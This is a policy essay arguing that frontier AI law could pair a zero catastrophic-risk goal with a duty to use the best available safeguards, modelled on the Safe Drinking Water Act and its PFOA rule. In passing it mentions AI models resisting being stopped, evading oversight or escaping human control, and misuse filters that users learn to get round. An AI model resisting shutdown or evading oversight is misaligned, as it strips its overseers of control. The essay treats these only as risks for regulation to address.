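# Zero catastrophic-risk goals and best-available safeguards as a model for AI law

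## How the Safe Drinking Water Act pairs a health goal with a feasible limit

Congress passed the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1974 to regulate the quality of public tap water in the United States. It covers any system that pipes water to at least 15 connections or regularly serves at least 25 people. For most regulated contaminants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes both a health goal and an enforceable limit. The health goal is the level at which the agency expects no harm to anyone. It is often zero, and missing it carries no penalty. The enforceable limit is the legal maximum, which the agency must set as close to the health goal as feasible.

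A law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, could copy this design. Its goal would be zero catastrophic risk, and developers would have to use the best available safeguards. The main alternatives are a cost-benefit test, under which a developer must take a precaution only if its benefits exceed its costs, and a risk ceiling, which no developer may exceed even if no feasible safeguard would bring the risk below it. Choosing among the three requires some familiarity with the text of the water law, because its definition of "feasible" and its exceptions largely determine what the law demands in practice.

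Congress arrived at the present text by trial and error. The 1974 Act left EPA free to regulate further contaminants, but by 1985 the agency had added few to its initial list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2024). In 1986 Congress required EPA to regulate 83 contaminants within three years and 25 more every three years after that. Utilities, state regulators and EPA complained that this quota took no account of which contaminants were most dangerous. In 1993 a waterborne parasite in Milwaukee's public supply caused an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis, and members of Congress asked whether the quota had drawn EPA's attention away from acute threats. The 1996 amendments replaced the quota with a process that ranks contaminants by their health effects and by how often they occur in water. By 2024 EPA had issued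 regulations for 100 contaminants.

### The health goal

Section 300g-1(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* calls the health goal the "maximum contaminant level goal". EPA must set the goal at a level where "no known or anticipated adverse effects on the health of persons occur", with "an adequate margin of safety". Because the definition includes "anticipated" effects, the agency need not wait for proven injuries. The definition does not mention cost, treatment or detection, so goals are sometimes set at levels that water systems cannot reach, as EPA acknowledges in its public guidance. The agency takes infants, the elderly and people with weak immune systems into account when it sets the goals.

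For a chemical that causes cancer, EPA sets the goal at zero if the risk rises in proportion to the dose at low concentrations, or if scientists lack the information to tell whether a harmless dose exists. The agency states this rule in its *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024), which covers a family of long-lived industrial chemicals. EPA therefore does not need proof that a trace of a chemical hurts people to set a goal of zero. Where the evidence supports a safe dose, EPA sets the goal above zero. For harms other than cancer, it works from an estimate of the daily intake that a person can tolerate for a lifetime. Disease-causing microbes also get a goal of zero, because swallowing a single one may make someone ill.

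### What "feasible" means

The enforceable limit, which the statute calls the "maximum contaminant level", must be "as close to the maximum contaminant level goal as is feasible". Congress defined "feasible", a word that could otherwise excuse almost any limit. The definition is a single sentence, and each of its phrases constrains somebody.

A level is feasible if suppliers can reach it with "the best technology, treatment techniques and other means". Because the benchmark is the best method, it doesn't help a utility to show that its equipment is typical of the industry. "Other means" can include measures besides equipment, such as switching to a cleaner source of water. Congress also set a minimum for one class of contaminant, synthetic organic chemicals. It declared granular activated carbon, a filter material, feasible for controlling them, and any method that EPA designates as the best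 for them must work at least as well as the carbon.

The means must be ones "which the Administrator finds" to be available. The Administrator is the head of EPA. Suppliers can comment on a proposed rule and sue over a final one, but they do not make the finding.

EPA can make this finding only after examining a technology's efficacy "under field conditions and not solely under laboratory conditions", so laboratory results count but are not enough alone. In the PFAS rule, EPA asked, among other things, whether water systems were already using each technology, whether treatment studies gave enough design detail to model its cost, and whether it needed further research. A promising prototype would fail the first of these tests. The requirement protects suppliers from having to buy unproven technology, but it also causes delay, because a better method cannot tighten the limit until someone has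 tried it under field conditions.

EPA reads feasibility to include measurement as well as treatment. It relies on a 1995 Senate report that mentions the analytical limits of testing technology, and on another section of the Act, which permits a numeric limit only if determining the contaminant's level is economically and technologically feasible. On this reading, a limit that laboratories cannot check is not feasible, even if treatment could meet it.

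The last phrase, "taking cost into consideration", doesn't specify whose cost or how much is acceptable. EPA interprets it using a 1974 House report and asks what large metropolitan or regional water systems can reasonably afford. The Congressional Research Service cites a passage from the same report saying that such systems, starting from relatively clean source water, should be able to achieve the standard. At this step, EPA considers whether the strongest suppliers can afford the standard and doesn't compare the cost with the number of illnesses it would prevent.

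That choice of reference group puts pressure on the systems outside it. More than half of the country's community water systems serve 500 people or fewer, though together they serve only about 1.4 percent of the people who get water from community systems. Congress kept the benchmark but eased the burden on small systems. EPA must list technologies they can afford, and states can grant a struggling system a variance or extra time.

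EPA must also publish a list of the technologies it found feasible for meeting a limit, but where it sets a numeric limit, it may not require a supplier to use any of them. A supplier may meet the limit with a cheaper or newer method. The limit is a technology-based standard, meaning a legal duty that depends on what the best available methods can achieve and not on how much risk remains. If those methods leave substantial residual risk, the risk that persists after everyone has complied, that risk is lawful.

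### Where no number works, and where the limit can move

EPA may require a treatment technique, a process that replaces the numeric limit, only if it finds that measuring a contaminant is not economically or technologically feasible. It must identify processes that would prevent known or anticipated harm to the extent feasible. The regulator then checks the supplier's process because it cannot feasibly check the result. EPA's rules on filtering and disinfecting surface water work this way, as do its rules on controlling pipe corrosion to keep lead and copper out of tap water. Suppliers have little freedom to choose their own method under these rules, since EPA specifies the acceptable processes and a supplier that prefers another must apply for a variance.

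EPA may also set a limit looser than the feasible level. EPA's *SDWA Economic Analysis* lists three grounds for doing so, two of which concern side effects. Treatment for one contaminant may raise the concentration of another or interfere with the treatment that a different rule requires. In either case, EPA must minimize the overall health risk by balancing one contaminant against the other, without demanding more than is feasible.

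The remaining ground for departing from the feasible limit is cost, which was added in 1996. When EPA proposes a limit, it must publish a determination of whether the benefits justify the costs. If they do not, the agency may, but need not, choose a looser limit that reduces health risk as much as possible at a cost the benefits justify. EPA cannot use this power if the benefits of the original limit would justify its costs for customers of large systems and of other systems unlikely to get a variance, taken together. That restriction does not apply if the contaminant occurs almost entirely in small systems. EPA also cannot use the power for *Cryptosporidium*, the parasite behind the Milwaukee outbreak, or for certain disinfectants and their by-products. A court will overturn the agency's judgment about costs and benefits only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", a deferential standard.

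Until 1996, the Act was a pure best-technology statute. The EPA still bases each limit on what is feasible, but it can now relax that limit after comparing costs with benefits.

EPA must review each regulation at least every six years and revise it where appropriate, considering new evidence on health effects, treatment and measurement methods. Each revision must maintain or increase health protection. Better filters or instruments can therefore lead to a tighter limit, but a later administration that thinks a limit is too strict cannot loosen it if doing so would reduce protection. New limits take effect three years after EPA issues them, with up to two more years if suppliers need to build something.

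### A worked example: PFOA

Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) is one of the PFAS, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used in stain repellents, water repellents and firefighting foam. These chemicals break down very slowly and build up in the body. In April 2024, EPA issued a rule on PFOA and five related chemicals that shows each step of the Act's process in order.

EPA set the health goal for PFOA at zero because it classified the chemical as likely to cause cancer in humans and found no evidence of a dose below which the risk becomes negligible. It based the classification on both human and animal studies. Some commenters objected that the rat tumors were not relevant to people, or that the human studies were too uncertain. EPA replied that several biological mechanisms could explain the tumors, some of them plausibly relevant to humans.

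EPA next considered treatment. It found that granular activated carbon and ion exchange, which captures PFOA on resin beads, had both worked in the field. Both could reduce PFOA to 4.0 parts per trillion or lower at a cost that large metropolitan systems could afford. EPA could have set a stricter limit than it did if treatment had been the only constraint.

EPA did not set a lower enforceable limit for PFOA because laboratories could not measure smaller amounts reliably enough. Laboratories can often detect PFOA at concentrations too low to quantify reliably, so EPA determines the practical quantitation level, the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure with specified precision and accuracy in routine work. EPA set this level at 4.0 parts per trillion for PFOA, based on a statistical estimate, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 75 percent of laboratories could achieve it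 using a specified method. It then set the enforceable limit at the same figure. EPA typically sets the limit at the practical quantitation level when the health goal is zero and treatment is feasible, as it did for benzene and vinyl chloride in 1987.

Commenters criticized the figure from both sides. Some wanted a stricter limit because some laboratories could already measure below 4.0 parts per trillion. They had some evidence, since 47 of the 53 laboratories that applied to take part in a national monitoring program had confirmed a reporting level of 2 parts per trillion or lower. EPA considered readings in that range useful for screening but too imprecise to justify a costly compliance decision. It also said that nobody had shown that three quarters of laboratories nationwide could reliably quantify levels below 4.0. It is odd that the benchmark for measurement is a level most laboratories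 can attain, when the benchmark for treatment is the best technology.

Utilities asked for a limit of 5.0 or 10.0, because a limit set at the lowest level that can be measured reliably would give them no warning before a violation. EPA answered that the compliance formula already allows some leeway, because it uses a running annual average in which any reading below 4.0 counts as zero. A system with one quarterly reading of 7.0 and three readings below 4.0 would average 1.75 and comply.

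For PFHxS, another chemical in the rule, the health goal is 10 parts per trillion. Laboratories can reliably measure less than that, and the same treatments remove it, so EPA set the enforceable limit at 10 as well. Under the statute, the limit differs from the goal only where treatment, measurement or cost gets in the way, and the gap can narrow. In the national survey of 2012 to 2016, laboratories had to report PFOA only at 20 parts per trillion or more; in the survey of 2022 to 2025, they had to report it at 4 or more. If EPA had applied the same reasoning a decade earlier, it would probably have set the PFOA limit nearer 20, even with the same knowledge of what was safe.

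EPA did not use the 1996 power to loosen the limit. It estimated that the whole rule would have quantifiable benefits of $1,549.40 million a year, slightly more than the quantifiable costs of $1,548.64 million, and concluded that the benefits justified the costs once it considered the effects it could not quantify.

EPA has so far kept the PFOA limit through a change of administration. According to *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a timeline by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA said in May 2025 that it would keep defending the limit against a lawsuit by utilities and industry. The federal appeals court in Washington heard argument in the case on September 18, 2026. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would keep the limit but let suppliers request two more years to meet it, until 2031. A companion proposal would rescind the limits for PFHxS and two other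 chemicals, along with a rule on mixtures. The Act's ban on weakening protection mentions revisions but not rescission, and EPA has argued in court that it failed to follow the Act's public comment procedures when it issued those standards. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reports that EPA had finalized neither proposal as of November 21, 2026, so the 2024 requirements stood. At the start of December 2026, PFOA thus has a goal of zero and a legal limit of 4.0 parts per trillion, which suppliers do not have to meet until April 2029.

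### Frontier AI and its safeguards

In the AI version of this design, the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, takes the place of the water supplier. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, but these abilities also worry people. Someone might use a model to help build a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into the computers that run a power grid. A model might also pursue goals its developer never intended and resist attempts to stop it. Catastrophic risk is the risk that events like these cause mass death or very large damage, though each law or bill sets its own threshold for deaths or damage. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of such harm. Misuse filters block dangerous requests and answers, security measures keep thieves from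 copying the model, and monitoring looks for signs that a user or the model itself is doing something harmful. A developer can also restrict release by offering a model only to vetted customers or withholding it altogether.

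## What the same design would require of frontier AI developers

As of early December 2026, no bill, statute or article appears to pair a goal of zero catastrophic risk with a legal duty to use the best available safeguards. An AI law on the water model would have to combine parts that now exist separately.

Scholars have also considered other kinds of regulation as models for AI law. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considered whether governments could license AI models as the US Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs, and found several reasons to think that a simple version would fit badly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) looks for lessons in the regulation of the Industrial Revolution. The feasibility duty most closely resembles the British safety principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable".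 According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which considers the principle for frontier AI, whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In water law, the regulator makes the comparable judgment for the whole industry at once. The AI proposal closest to the water-law design is probably *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It has federal safety standards that could never become weaker, but no zero goal.

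### A specimen statute

The table adapts the main clauses of the water law into an illustrative AI law with placeholder deadlines. It leaves out the power EPA gained in 1996 to loosen a limit whose benefits do not justify its costs, because that power would make the AI law partly a cost-benefit test.

| Water law | Specimen AI law | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The health goal is the level with no known or anticipated harm, plus a margin of safety. | The regulator sets a goal of zero catastrophic risk for each hazard on its list. | Good as an aim. Zero is a concentration in water and a probability here, so nobody can confirm that a developer has reached it. |
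| The limit is as close to the goal as is feasible. | Developers must bring the risk as close to zero as is feasible. | Partial. No number can yet stand for the limit, so the law has to specify safeguards. |
| EPA must examine a technology under field conditions, not solely in the laboratory. | A safeguard counts as available only after it has worked in real deployment, not only in a developer's tests. | Partial. Deployment reveals a safeguard's failures more readily than its successes. |
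| Activated carbon is feasible for synthetic organic chemicals, and the best method must match it. | Misuse filters are feasible for weapons hazards, and the best safeguard must match them. | Partial. People look for ways around a filter. |
| EPA may approve a different technique that is at least as efficient. | The regulator may approve a different safeguard that is at least as effective. | Good, if both safeguards can take the same test. |
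| EPA may depart from the feasible level if treatment would make another contaminant worse or hinder its removal. | The regulator may adjust a safeguard that would increase another catastrophic risk or weaken another safeguard. | Good. |
| EPA reviews each rule at least every six years, and a revision may not reduce protection. | The regulator reviews each rule every year, and neither revision nor repeal may reduce protection. | Good, but six years is far too slow. |
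| Suppliers normally get three years to comply, and sometimes five. | New models must comply before release. Models already in service get 90 days. | Poor. Three years could span several generations of models. |

### What the law would regulate

The definitions in the U.S. Congress's *Safe Drinking Water Act* (1974) apply the enforceable limit to water "delivered to any user of a public water system". EPA's rules can also cover the quality of the water a supplier takes in, but the limit does not. Congress had no reason to apply the limit elsewhere, since water cannot make people ill until they drink it.

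An AI model can do harm without reaching a customer. A thief might copy it from the developer's servers, an employee might misuse it, or the model might act against its developer's wishes while doing the company's own work. Drafters must therefore choose whether the law applies to a model, a deployment, internal use or a developer, and each option leaves a gap in the law's coverage.

A law that applies to models needs a test for which models it covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training computation is a poor proxy for danger. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.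 Models of this type also perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Training computation is also hard to define, because a drafter has to decide, for example, whether to count the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or used in a training run that failed and restarted.

The law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. That would target the hazard more directly, but, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their own models.

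Deployment is the nearest equivalent to water from the tap. A drafter could define it with wording from a model bill on product liability by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. The bill refers to making a model available to third parties in the course of business, including by hosting it, licensing it, or letting other companies' software connect to it. A rule limited to deployment would not cover a model that the developer keeps for itself, however dangerous, or the theft of a model before its release.

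A different approach, regulating what customers do with AI, can reach a very large number of people who have little control over the hazard. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, insurance and other services. They think a small firm might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. They also note that a model's most worrying properties can arise during training, and its users have little ability to detect or correct them.

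California's law already covers internal use. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the framework has to cover the model's internal use, including the chance that the model evades oversight. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, adds that the developer must review its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it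 extensively in-house.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers, and their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. Their best argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. They imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that has no secret biological knowledge and a much weaker model that does. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they might be. Both could pass under a rule that applied to one model at a time. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) likewise recommends that federal reviews target developers, because a system's abilities come from its models, the software around them and the computing power behind them.

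A spending threshold also leaves a gap, because if a small model like o1-mini can rival large ones, a company that spends much less than $1 billion may eventually train something dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, applies its strictest duties only to developers above both a revenue and a spending threshold. King notes in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill could therefore miss a company that spends over $10 billion before it earns anything. The Future of Life Institute model bill avoids this problem by covering anyone who controls a frontier model, along with companies under the same management, though it uses training compute as one of its tests.

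California already mixes these approaches. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that some duties bind every frontier developer and others only the large ones. The specimen similarly uses spending to decide which developers to cover, then applies to all of a covered developer's models, alone and in combination, from the time the developer stores them. It requires different safeguards for storage, internal use and deployment. This is a bigger job than regulating tap water, and the regulator would need to inspect a company's internal operations.

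### A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon

Suppose a covered developer has just trained a new model. Capability evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, suggest that this one could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer wants its own researchers to start using the model at once and plans to sell online access in two months.

The regulator would first have to put biological weapons on its list of hazards. Under the U.S. Code, EPA can regulate a new contaminant if it may harm health, it occurs or is substantially likely to occur in public water at worrying levels, and regulation offers a meaningful opportunity to reduce the risk. The equivalent findings for AI would not be hard to make, because an attack could kill a great many people, the evaluations suggest that models can help with one, and safeguards can make that help harder to obtain. The regulator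 would not have to wait for an attack, because the goal covers anticipated harm as well as known harm.

The goal would then be something like zero risk that a frontier model materially contributes to a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. California's law supplies the threshold and the word "materially", which excludes a model that only repeats what a school textbook contains. EPA sets a goal of zero for a carcinogen when it cannot identify a harmless dose. An AI regulator could similarly argue that nobody knows how much expert help is safe to give a would-be attacker. The goal itself would not require the developer to do anything.

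Next, the regulator has to decide whether it can measure the risk well enough to set a numeric limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major framework for regulating AI has specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, or how to verify compliance with such a threshold. Given this, the regulator would probably find measurement infeasible and require a treatment technique, which is a set of safeguards, instead of a numeric limit. As in water law, the developer could then no longer choose its own method.

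The regulator must now find out which safeguards, such as misuse filters, are the best available. Evidence from live products could include how often outside testers got past a filter, how quickly developers closed the gaps, and how many legitimate biologists it blocked. A filter that had done well only in its maker's own tests would not qualify. Its maker could gather the missing evidence by running it alongside an approved filter, or by releasing a model to a small group of vetted customers. This evidence would still be weaker than EPA's, because an engineer can measure PFOA before and after water passes through carbon. A filter's record in the field can show how well it resists testers, but attempts at biological attack are so rare that the record can show hardly anything about attacks the filter has prevented.

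The legislature could name such filters as the minimum safeguard, as the carbon clause does with activated carbon. That clause binds EPA, not the suppliers. The AI version would likewise bind the regulator, so that it could not give in to industry pressure and decide that a warning in the terms of service was the best available safeguard. But filters are a much less steady benchmark than carbon, because people share tricks for evading them, while PFOA does not change in response to carbon. A filter that stopped nearly everything last year may be easy to beat today, so the statute would have to name the type of safeguard and let the regulator update the test of its strength.

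Restricted release is harder to classify. Water law includes "other means" among the ways of reaching a feasible level, and for AI these could include not releasing the model. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Water law doesn't have to deal with this option because a town cannot do without water. If the regulator could always treat withholding a model as feasible, only the vague phrase "taking cost into consideration" would keep the duty to come as close to zero as feasible from becoming a ban on releasing any model that carries some catastrophic risk.

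Under the specimen, the regulator can limit risky functions to vetted users but cannot keep a model off the market once the developer has all the required safeguards in place. Release is therefore lawful even if the best safeguards still leave a substantial chance of a biological attack. A risk ceiling could forbid such a release. The European Union's Code of Practice is closer to this approach, since AI developers who follow it judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

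In this example, the regulator's list for biological weapons has four safeguards: security against theft of the model, a misuse filter, monitoring of accounts for suspicious patterns, and identity checks for anyone who needs advanced help with biology. The developer must secure the model as soon as it exists, and must restrict and monitor its researchers' access before they start work. All four safeguards must be running before any customer can use the model. The developer must also keep records, because an inspector who cannot measure the risk can only check what the company did.

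The developer might prefer to remove dangerous biology from the model's training data instead of using the filter. Under the U.S. Code, EPA can excuse a supplier from a required treatment technique if someone shows that an alternative is at least as efficient in lowering the contaminant's level. An AI regulator could compare the two methods by having the same outside testers try to get dangerous help from a filtered model and from one trained on the reduced data. It would also have to test the developer's models together, because otherwise the developer could remove the dangerous knowledge from its strongest model and leave it in a weaker one that the same customer can use.

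The exception for side effects may be needed for monitoring. To detect a plot spread over several accounts, the developer would want to store conversations about dangerous biology, but a thief who stole them might find the instructions that the filter is meant to block. The regulator could shorten the storage period or have the developer keep only summaries, even if that made monitoring somewhat less effective. The specimen limits this exception to catastrophic risks, just as the water statute limits it to health risks from drinking water. If the filter slows vaccine research, the regulator would weigh that against the filter when deciding what is feasible, unless the delay itself raised the risk of catastrophe.

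The developer would violate the law if it switched off the filter for a large customer, even if that customer never asked a dangerous question. It would also violate the law if its researchers used the model without the required access controls, even if no member of the public had used it. But if the developer followed every rule and an attacker still got past the safeguards and killed hundreds of people, the law would have completely failed to meet its goal, yet the developer would not have violated it. A water supplier is in the same position if a customer falls ill from a lawful trace of PFOA, though one failure in water treatment is very unlikely to do as much damage.

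Penalties would need to be much larger than in water law. The U.S. Code allows a court to fine a water supplier up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, or about $9 million for a full year. A company that spends billions on AI could treat that as a minor expense. The rules on public notice would also need to change. When a violation could cause serious harm through short-term exposure, a water supplier must warn its customers within 24 hours of learning about it, and they can then drink something else. An immediate public warning that an AI model's filter had stopped working would mainly help attackers, so the developer should tell the regulator within 24 hours and the public after the filter is repaired.

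Suppose that a year later, evidence from the field favors a stronger filter. The regulator can require it, but cannot go back to a weaker one or repeal the rule if doing so would reduce protection. The specimen mentions repeal to avoid a gap in the water law. Annual review is more frequent than EPA's six-year review, but California already requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. Congress also set a faster schedule for water before 1996, when EPA had to review each rule every three years and tighten it whenever better technology permitted. New rules then took effect after 18 months.

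Water suppliers need time to comply because they may have to build a treatment plant while still serving customers. The specimen gives developers no grace period for unreleased models because they can postpone the launch. SB 53 similarly requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. A model already in service is more like a water supply because hospitals and businesses may depend on it, and 90 days would give its developer time to install the new filter without shutting the service down.

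The specimen could include another power from the U.S. Code for emergencies. EPA may issue an interim rule against an urgent threat to public health before analyzing the costs and benefits, but it must complete the analysis within three years. An AI regulator could use the same power if someone published a reliable way to defeat the approved filters.

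## The case for requiring the best available safeguards

Supporters of technology-based standards argue largely from experience. Before 1972, Congress tried to control water pollution with standards based on harm, but they achieved so little that it stopped using them as the main tool. It made the same change for toxic water pollution in 1977 and for toxic air pollution in 1990. The reasons for those failures are relevant to AI because a regulator would know even less about the chance of an AI catastrophe than officials knew about water pollution.

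### Why rules based on harm failed

The Water Quality Act of 1965 required each state to decide how clean its rivers and lakes should be and to take the lead in meeting that standard. By 1970, only half the states had adopted even rudimentary standards, according to *TMDLs IV* (Houck, 1999). More than 300,000 industrial facilities were discharging 22 billion gallons of wastewater a year, most of it untreated. Between 1948 and 1970, the federal government brought only one enforcement action.

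Politics explains part of this. Local industries pressured the states that wrote the standards, and a strict state could lose its factories to a lenient one. The standards were also hard to enforce. McCubbin (2006) explains in *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards* that regulators could enforce a standard against a factory only after showing that it was causing a violation in the river. They usually couldn't show this, because if twenty factories share a river that is too dirty, each can blame the others.

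The Clean Water Act of 1972 let the EPA skip that step. The agency works out how far an industry could cut its discharges with the best available technology, and permits set a limit for each plant on that basis. An inspector can then compare a plant's discharges with its limit. Congress kept the older standards for waters that stayed dirty even when every plant complied.

Congress made a similar change for toxic air pollution in 1990. EPA had listed only seven hazardous air pollutants for regulation in two decades, so Congress listed 189 itself and ordered technology-based limits for all major sources. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that defends such standards, attributes the change to the difficulty of linking a discharge to an injury or finding the level at which a pollutant becomes dangerous. Congress also told EPA to set health-based rules later for the risk that remained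 under the technology-based limits.

The effect of an AI misuse filter on the chance of a biological attack is just as hard to show, and after an attack it might be impossible to prove whose model had helped. The regulator and the developer would argue about both questions in court if the law required developers to keep risk "reasonable", but if it required them to run the best available filter, the regulator would only have to show that the developer had not done so.

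The regulator would still have to assess risk to some extent. Agencies usually establish that a substance is dangerous before they ask what is feasible, and in 1980 a Supreme Court plurality required the federal workplace safety agency to find a "significant risk" before it could tighten its limit on benzene. McCubbin examined more than 100 EPA regulations and concluded that the agency also weighs risk when it decides which technology is "best", using simple measures such as the quantity and toxicity of the pollutants. An AI regulator choosing between two filters would need a similar rough measure, but it could rank them without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

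### Driesen's feasibility principle

This history explains why Congress changed its approach. The law professor David Driesen offered a justification for requiring regulators to reduce harm as far as is feasible and no further. In *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005), he argued that most technology-based statutes rest on a "feasibility principle". Under this principle, a regulator must require the greatest reduction in harm that is physically possible, but should normally avoid costs so high that they would cause widespread plant shutdowns. Within those limits, it may not choose a looser rule just to save money, even if a few weak plants would close.

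To apply the feasibility principle, engineers identify methods that could reduce the pollution and estimate how much each would achieve. The agency then works out what each method would cost and compares that with the industry's earnings and assets, so it never has to assign a monetary value to a death. A cost-benefit analyst needs the same information about the methods and their costs, but compares the cost with the value of the harm avoided.

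Driesen's white paper for the Center for Progressive Regulation (2004) illustrates this with cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. About one in 12 cotton mill workers had its most disabling form. For yarn manufacturing, unions wanted a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic meter of air, and the industry proposed 500. The workplace safety agency rejected 500 because it would have left many workers ill, and 100 because the industry lacked the technical ability to reach it. It settled on 200. Manufacturers argued that the agency should have weighed costs against benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1981, holding that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except feasibility.

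The white paper's other main example concerns a single company that wanted to expand a zinc mine in Alaska. State officials accepted burners that would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 30 percent per unit. EPA insisted on a system that would cut them by 90 percent, which the state considered disproportionately expensive. The company had not disclosed the financial data that might have shown it could not afford the better system, and in 2004 the Supreme Court upheld EPA's order. Under a similar AI law, a developer that claimed it could not afford a safeguard would have to disclose financial data to support the claim.

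Driesen's moral argument compares how the harm from pollution and the cost of preventing it are distributed. Pollution gives particular people cancer, or gives their children birth defects, while a company can usually spread the cost of prevention over its customers. A rule that costs $100 million a year comes to a dollar each if 100 million people share it. Driesen cites figures showing that direct compliance costs were below 0.5 percent of the value of goods shipped in many industries, and below 2 percent in those with high pollution-control costs. But when plants close, the workers who lose their jobs are also particular people who suffer serious harm, so he would normally stop short of requiring controls that force plants to close.

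The cost may also turn out lower than expected. Many companies had considered ozone-depleting chemicals essential, but when governments began to phase them out, some companies switched to soap and water and saved money. Colburn (2017), in *Technology-Based?*, cites studies showing that regulators overestimate the cost of rules more often than they underestimate it, mainly because they fail to foresee better methods. He adds that researchers have not yet rigorously established whether such rules systematically lead to innovation.

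Driesen admits that "widespread" is imprecise. The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner later criticized feasibility analysis more broadly, and Driesen replied in 2011.

### Wagner's defense and the record since 1972

While Driesen concentrates on costs, Wagner's 2000 article, *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, starts from the principle that a company whose work puts public health at risk should do its best to prevent harm, a duty most people would accept in ordinary life. She also argues that technology-based standards are easier to issue and enforce than the alternatives, treat companies even-handedly, and adapt well. Driesen cites her finding that agencies issued them at three to ten times the rate of the alternatives. Speed is important to his argument too, because regulated companies can afford to contest every step, and a rule that needs less analysis gives them less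 to contest.

Equal treatment matters most when companies compete. A plant that installs expensive controls voluntarily may lose business to one that doesn't, but a common standard removes that disadvantage. It can also spread the best plant's methods to the others. In a 1989 case that Driesen cites, some of the 36 facilities that recycled their wastewater had eliminated their discharges, and a federal appeals court ruled that EPA had acted arbitrarily by failing to consider recycling for its standard. But courts want evidence that other plants can match the best one. In 1976, another appeals court rejected a limit that EPA had based on one plant, which the agency had neither identified nor described in detail.

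AI developers face the same competitive pressure. According to ARI, all three leading developers walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the two years to mid-2026. A developer that keeps an expensive promise cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same. A legal duty, if enforced, would give it that assurance.

The main evidence for requiring the best available safeguards comes from the results of the Clean Water Act. Houck reports that industrial discharges fell "precipitously" after 1972. Pollution from municipal sewage systems fell by nearly 50 percent while the population they served doubled. Andreen (2003), in *Water Quality Today*, found large improvements in the water downstream of factories and sewage plants, in some places for hundreds of miles. The worst urban waters improved most. He found no significant harm to employment, growth or investment.

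The technology standards' share of the credit is hard to determine. Cities received nearly $128 billion in public money for treatment works, and the 1972 law also brought in national permits, deadlines and lawsuits by private citizens. The record is therefore better evidence for the whole package than for any one part. Fraas and Egorenkov (2015), in *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Rules Setting Best Available Technology Limits*, write that most accounts of the standards present "a mixed picture". Houck (1991), in *The Regulation of Toxic Pollutants Under the Clean Water Act*, examined technology standards alongside several other ways of controlling toxic discharges and found shortcomings including scientific uncertainty, delay and long court battles.

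Enforcement was weaker in practice than in theory. Andreen cites a survey in which nearly 30 percent of major dischargers were in significant violation of their permits at some time between January 2000 and March 2001. Clear limits make violations easy to prove, but someone still has to act on them. The Environmental Integrity Project (2024) adds that the limits for almost two thirds of industries are 30 to 50 years old, even though EPA must review them at least every five years.

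The technology standards apply to pipes and similar outlets. Their largest failure was leaving out most farm runoff, which Congress left to the states. Houck reports that farms supply nearly 90 percent of the nutrients behind the "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico, an area with too little oxygen for most sea life. A spending threshold could leave a similar gap in an AI law.

### The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint

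ARI's August 2026 blueprint would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computational operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects only a handful of companies to meet these criteria. The duties would also apply to models that a company uses only internally.

Each developer would publish a safety framework dealing with five kinds of risk:

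- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations
- models that act against human intentions or escape human control

The developer would explain in the framework how it tests for each risk, which results require it to respond, and when it will notify the government. ARI objects that state laws like California's do not guarantee that such frameworks are adequate. Under its blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but it could not reduce the public's safety margin from one cycle to the next.

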